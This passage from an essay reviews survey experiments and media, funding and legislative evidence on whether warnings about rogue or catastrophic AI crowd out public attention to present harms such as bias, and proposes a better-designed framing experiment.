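No published experiment seems to have compared how a story about "rogue" or "out of control" AI and the same story in different words affect people's concern about other harms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Between January and May 2026, American participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read a version that made the systems sound human. That version included the claim that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

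The researchers asked for opinions before and after the reading, and analysed responses from 815 people who passed a comprehension test. They compared changes in 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI and how much responsibility people gave to the user, the developer and the AI itself. For 12 of these, the data favoured the conclusion that the two wordings had similar effects, and the result for the other was unclear. This is some evidence against the concern that humanlike language excuses companies.

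In a single session, a separate group of 97 people read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. Afterwards, they had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But they assigned users and developers about as much responsibility as before, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive. These findings are less reliable than those from the comparison of wordings, because this group had no comparison group of its own and some of the questions after the reading differed from those before it.

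Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's substance than to its style. The word "rogue" may be partly substance and partly style. Replacing "patterns" with "behaviour" is a mild change, whereas "rogue" implies that the AI disobeyed and reminds some readers of the catastrophe that the 97 people read about. A better test would describe the attack on Hugging Face in three ways: as an attack by rogue AI, an attack by OpenAI's agents, and a security failure at OpenAI. Participants would then say who was to blame and divide a fixed number of hours of congressional hearings among bias, misuse and loss of control. Dividing the hours would measure how participants trade attention to one risk against attention to another, which separate ratings miss.

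### Which of the four claims the evidence reaches

The strongest evidence is about public concern, and it counts against the claim that one AI risk distracts from another. In three large experiments, reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms, and the 2026 polls fit that result. A small effect, or one that builds up over years, remains possible.

There is much less evidence on whether one AI risk takes news coverage from another. Bias got more coverage than existential risk in the count by Allaham and colleagues, but nobody knows how much it would have got without the coverage of existential risk. The evidence on funding is a handful of grants from one year. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding for work on bias, but not a gradual shift of donors to other causes.

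Legislators' time is the scarcest of the four and matters most for laws, but nobody has properly measured the effect on it. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. The speech shows that the warning reached people who set agendas, but not that they dropped anything to make room for it. A researcher could count the hours that committees spent on each harm over several years and check whether time on bias fell after events that drew attention to catastrophe. Even then, the effect of the warnings would be hard to separate from that of elections.

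None of these studies tests what happens when a single label, such as "rogue AI", covers several harms. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group headlines about one kind of risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues kept their six themes separate. Their results show how people respond to risks presented separately, but headlines about rogue AI often don't separate them.
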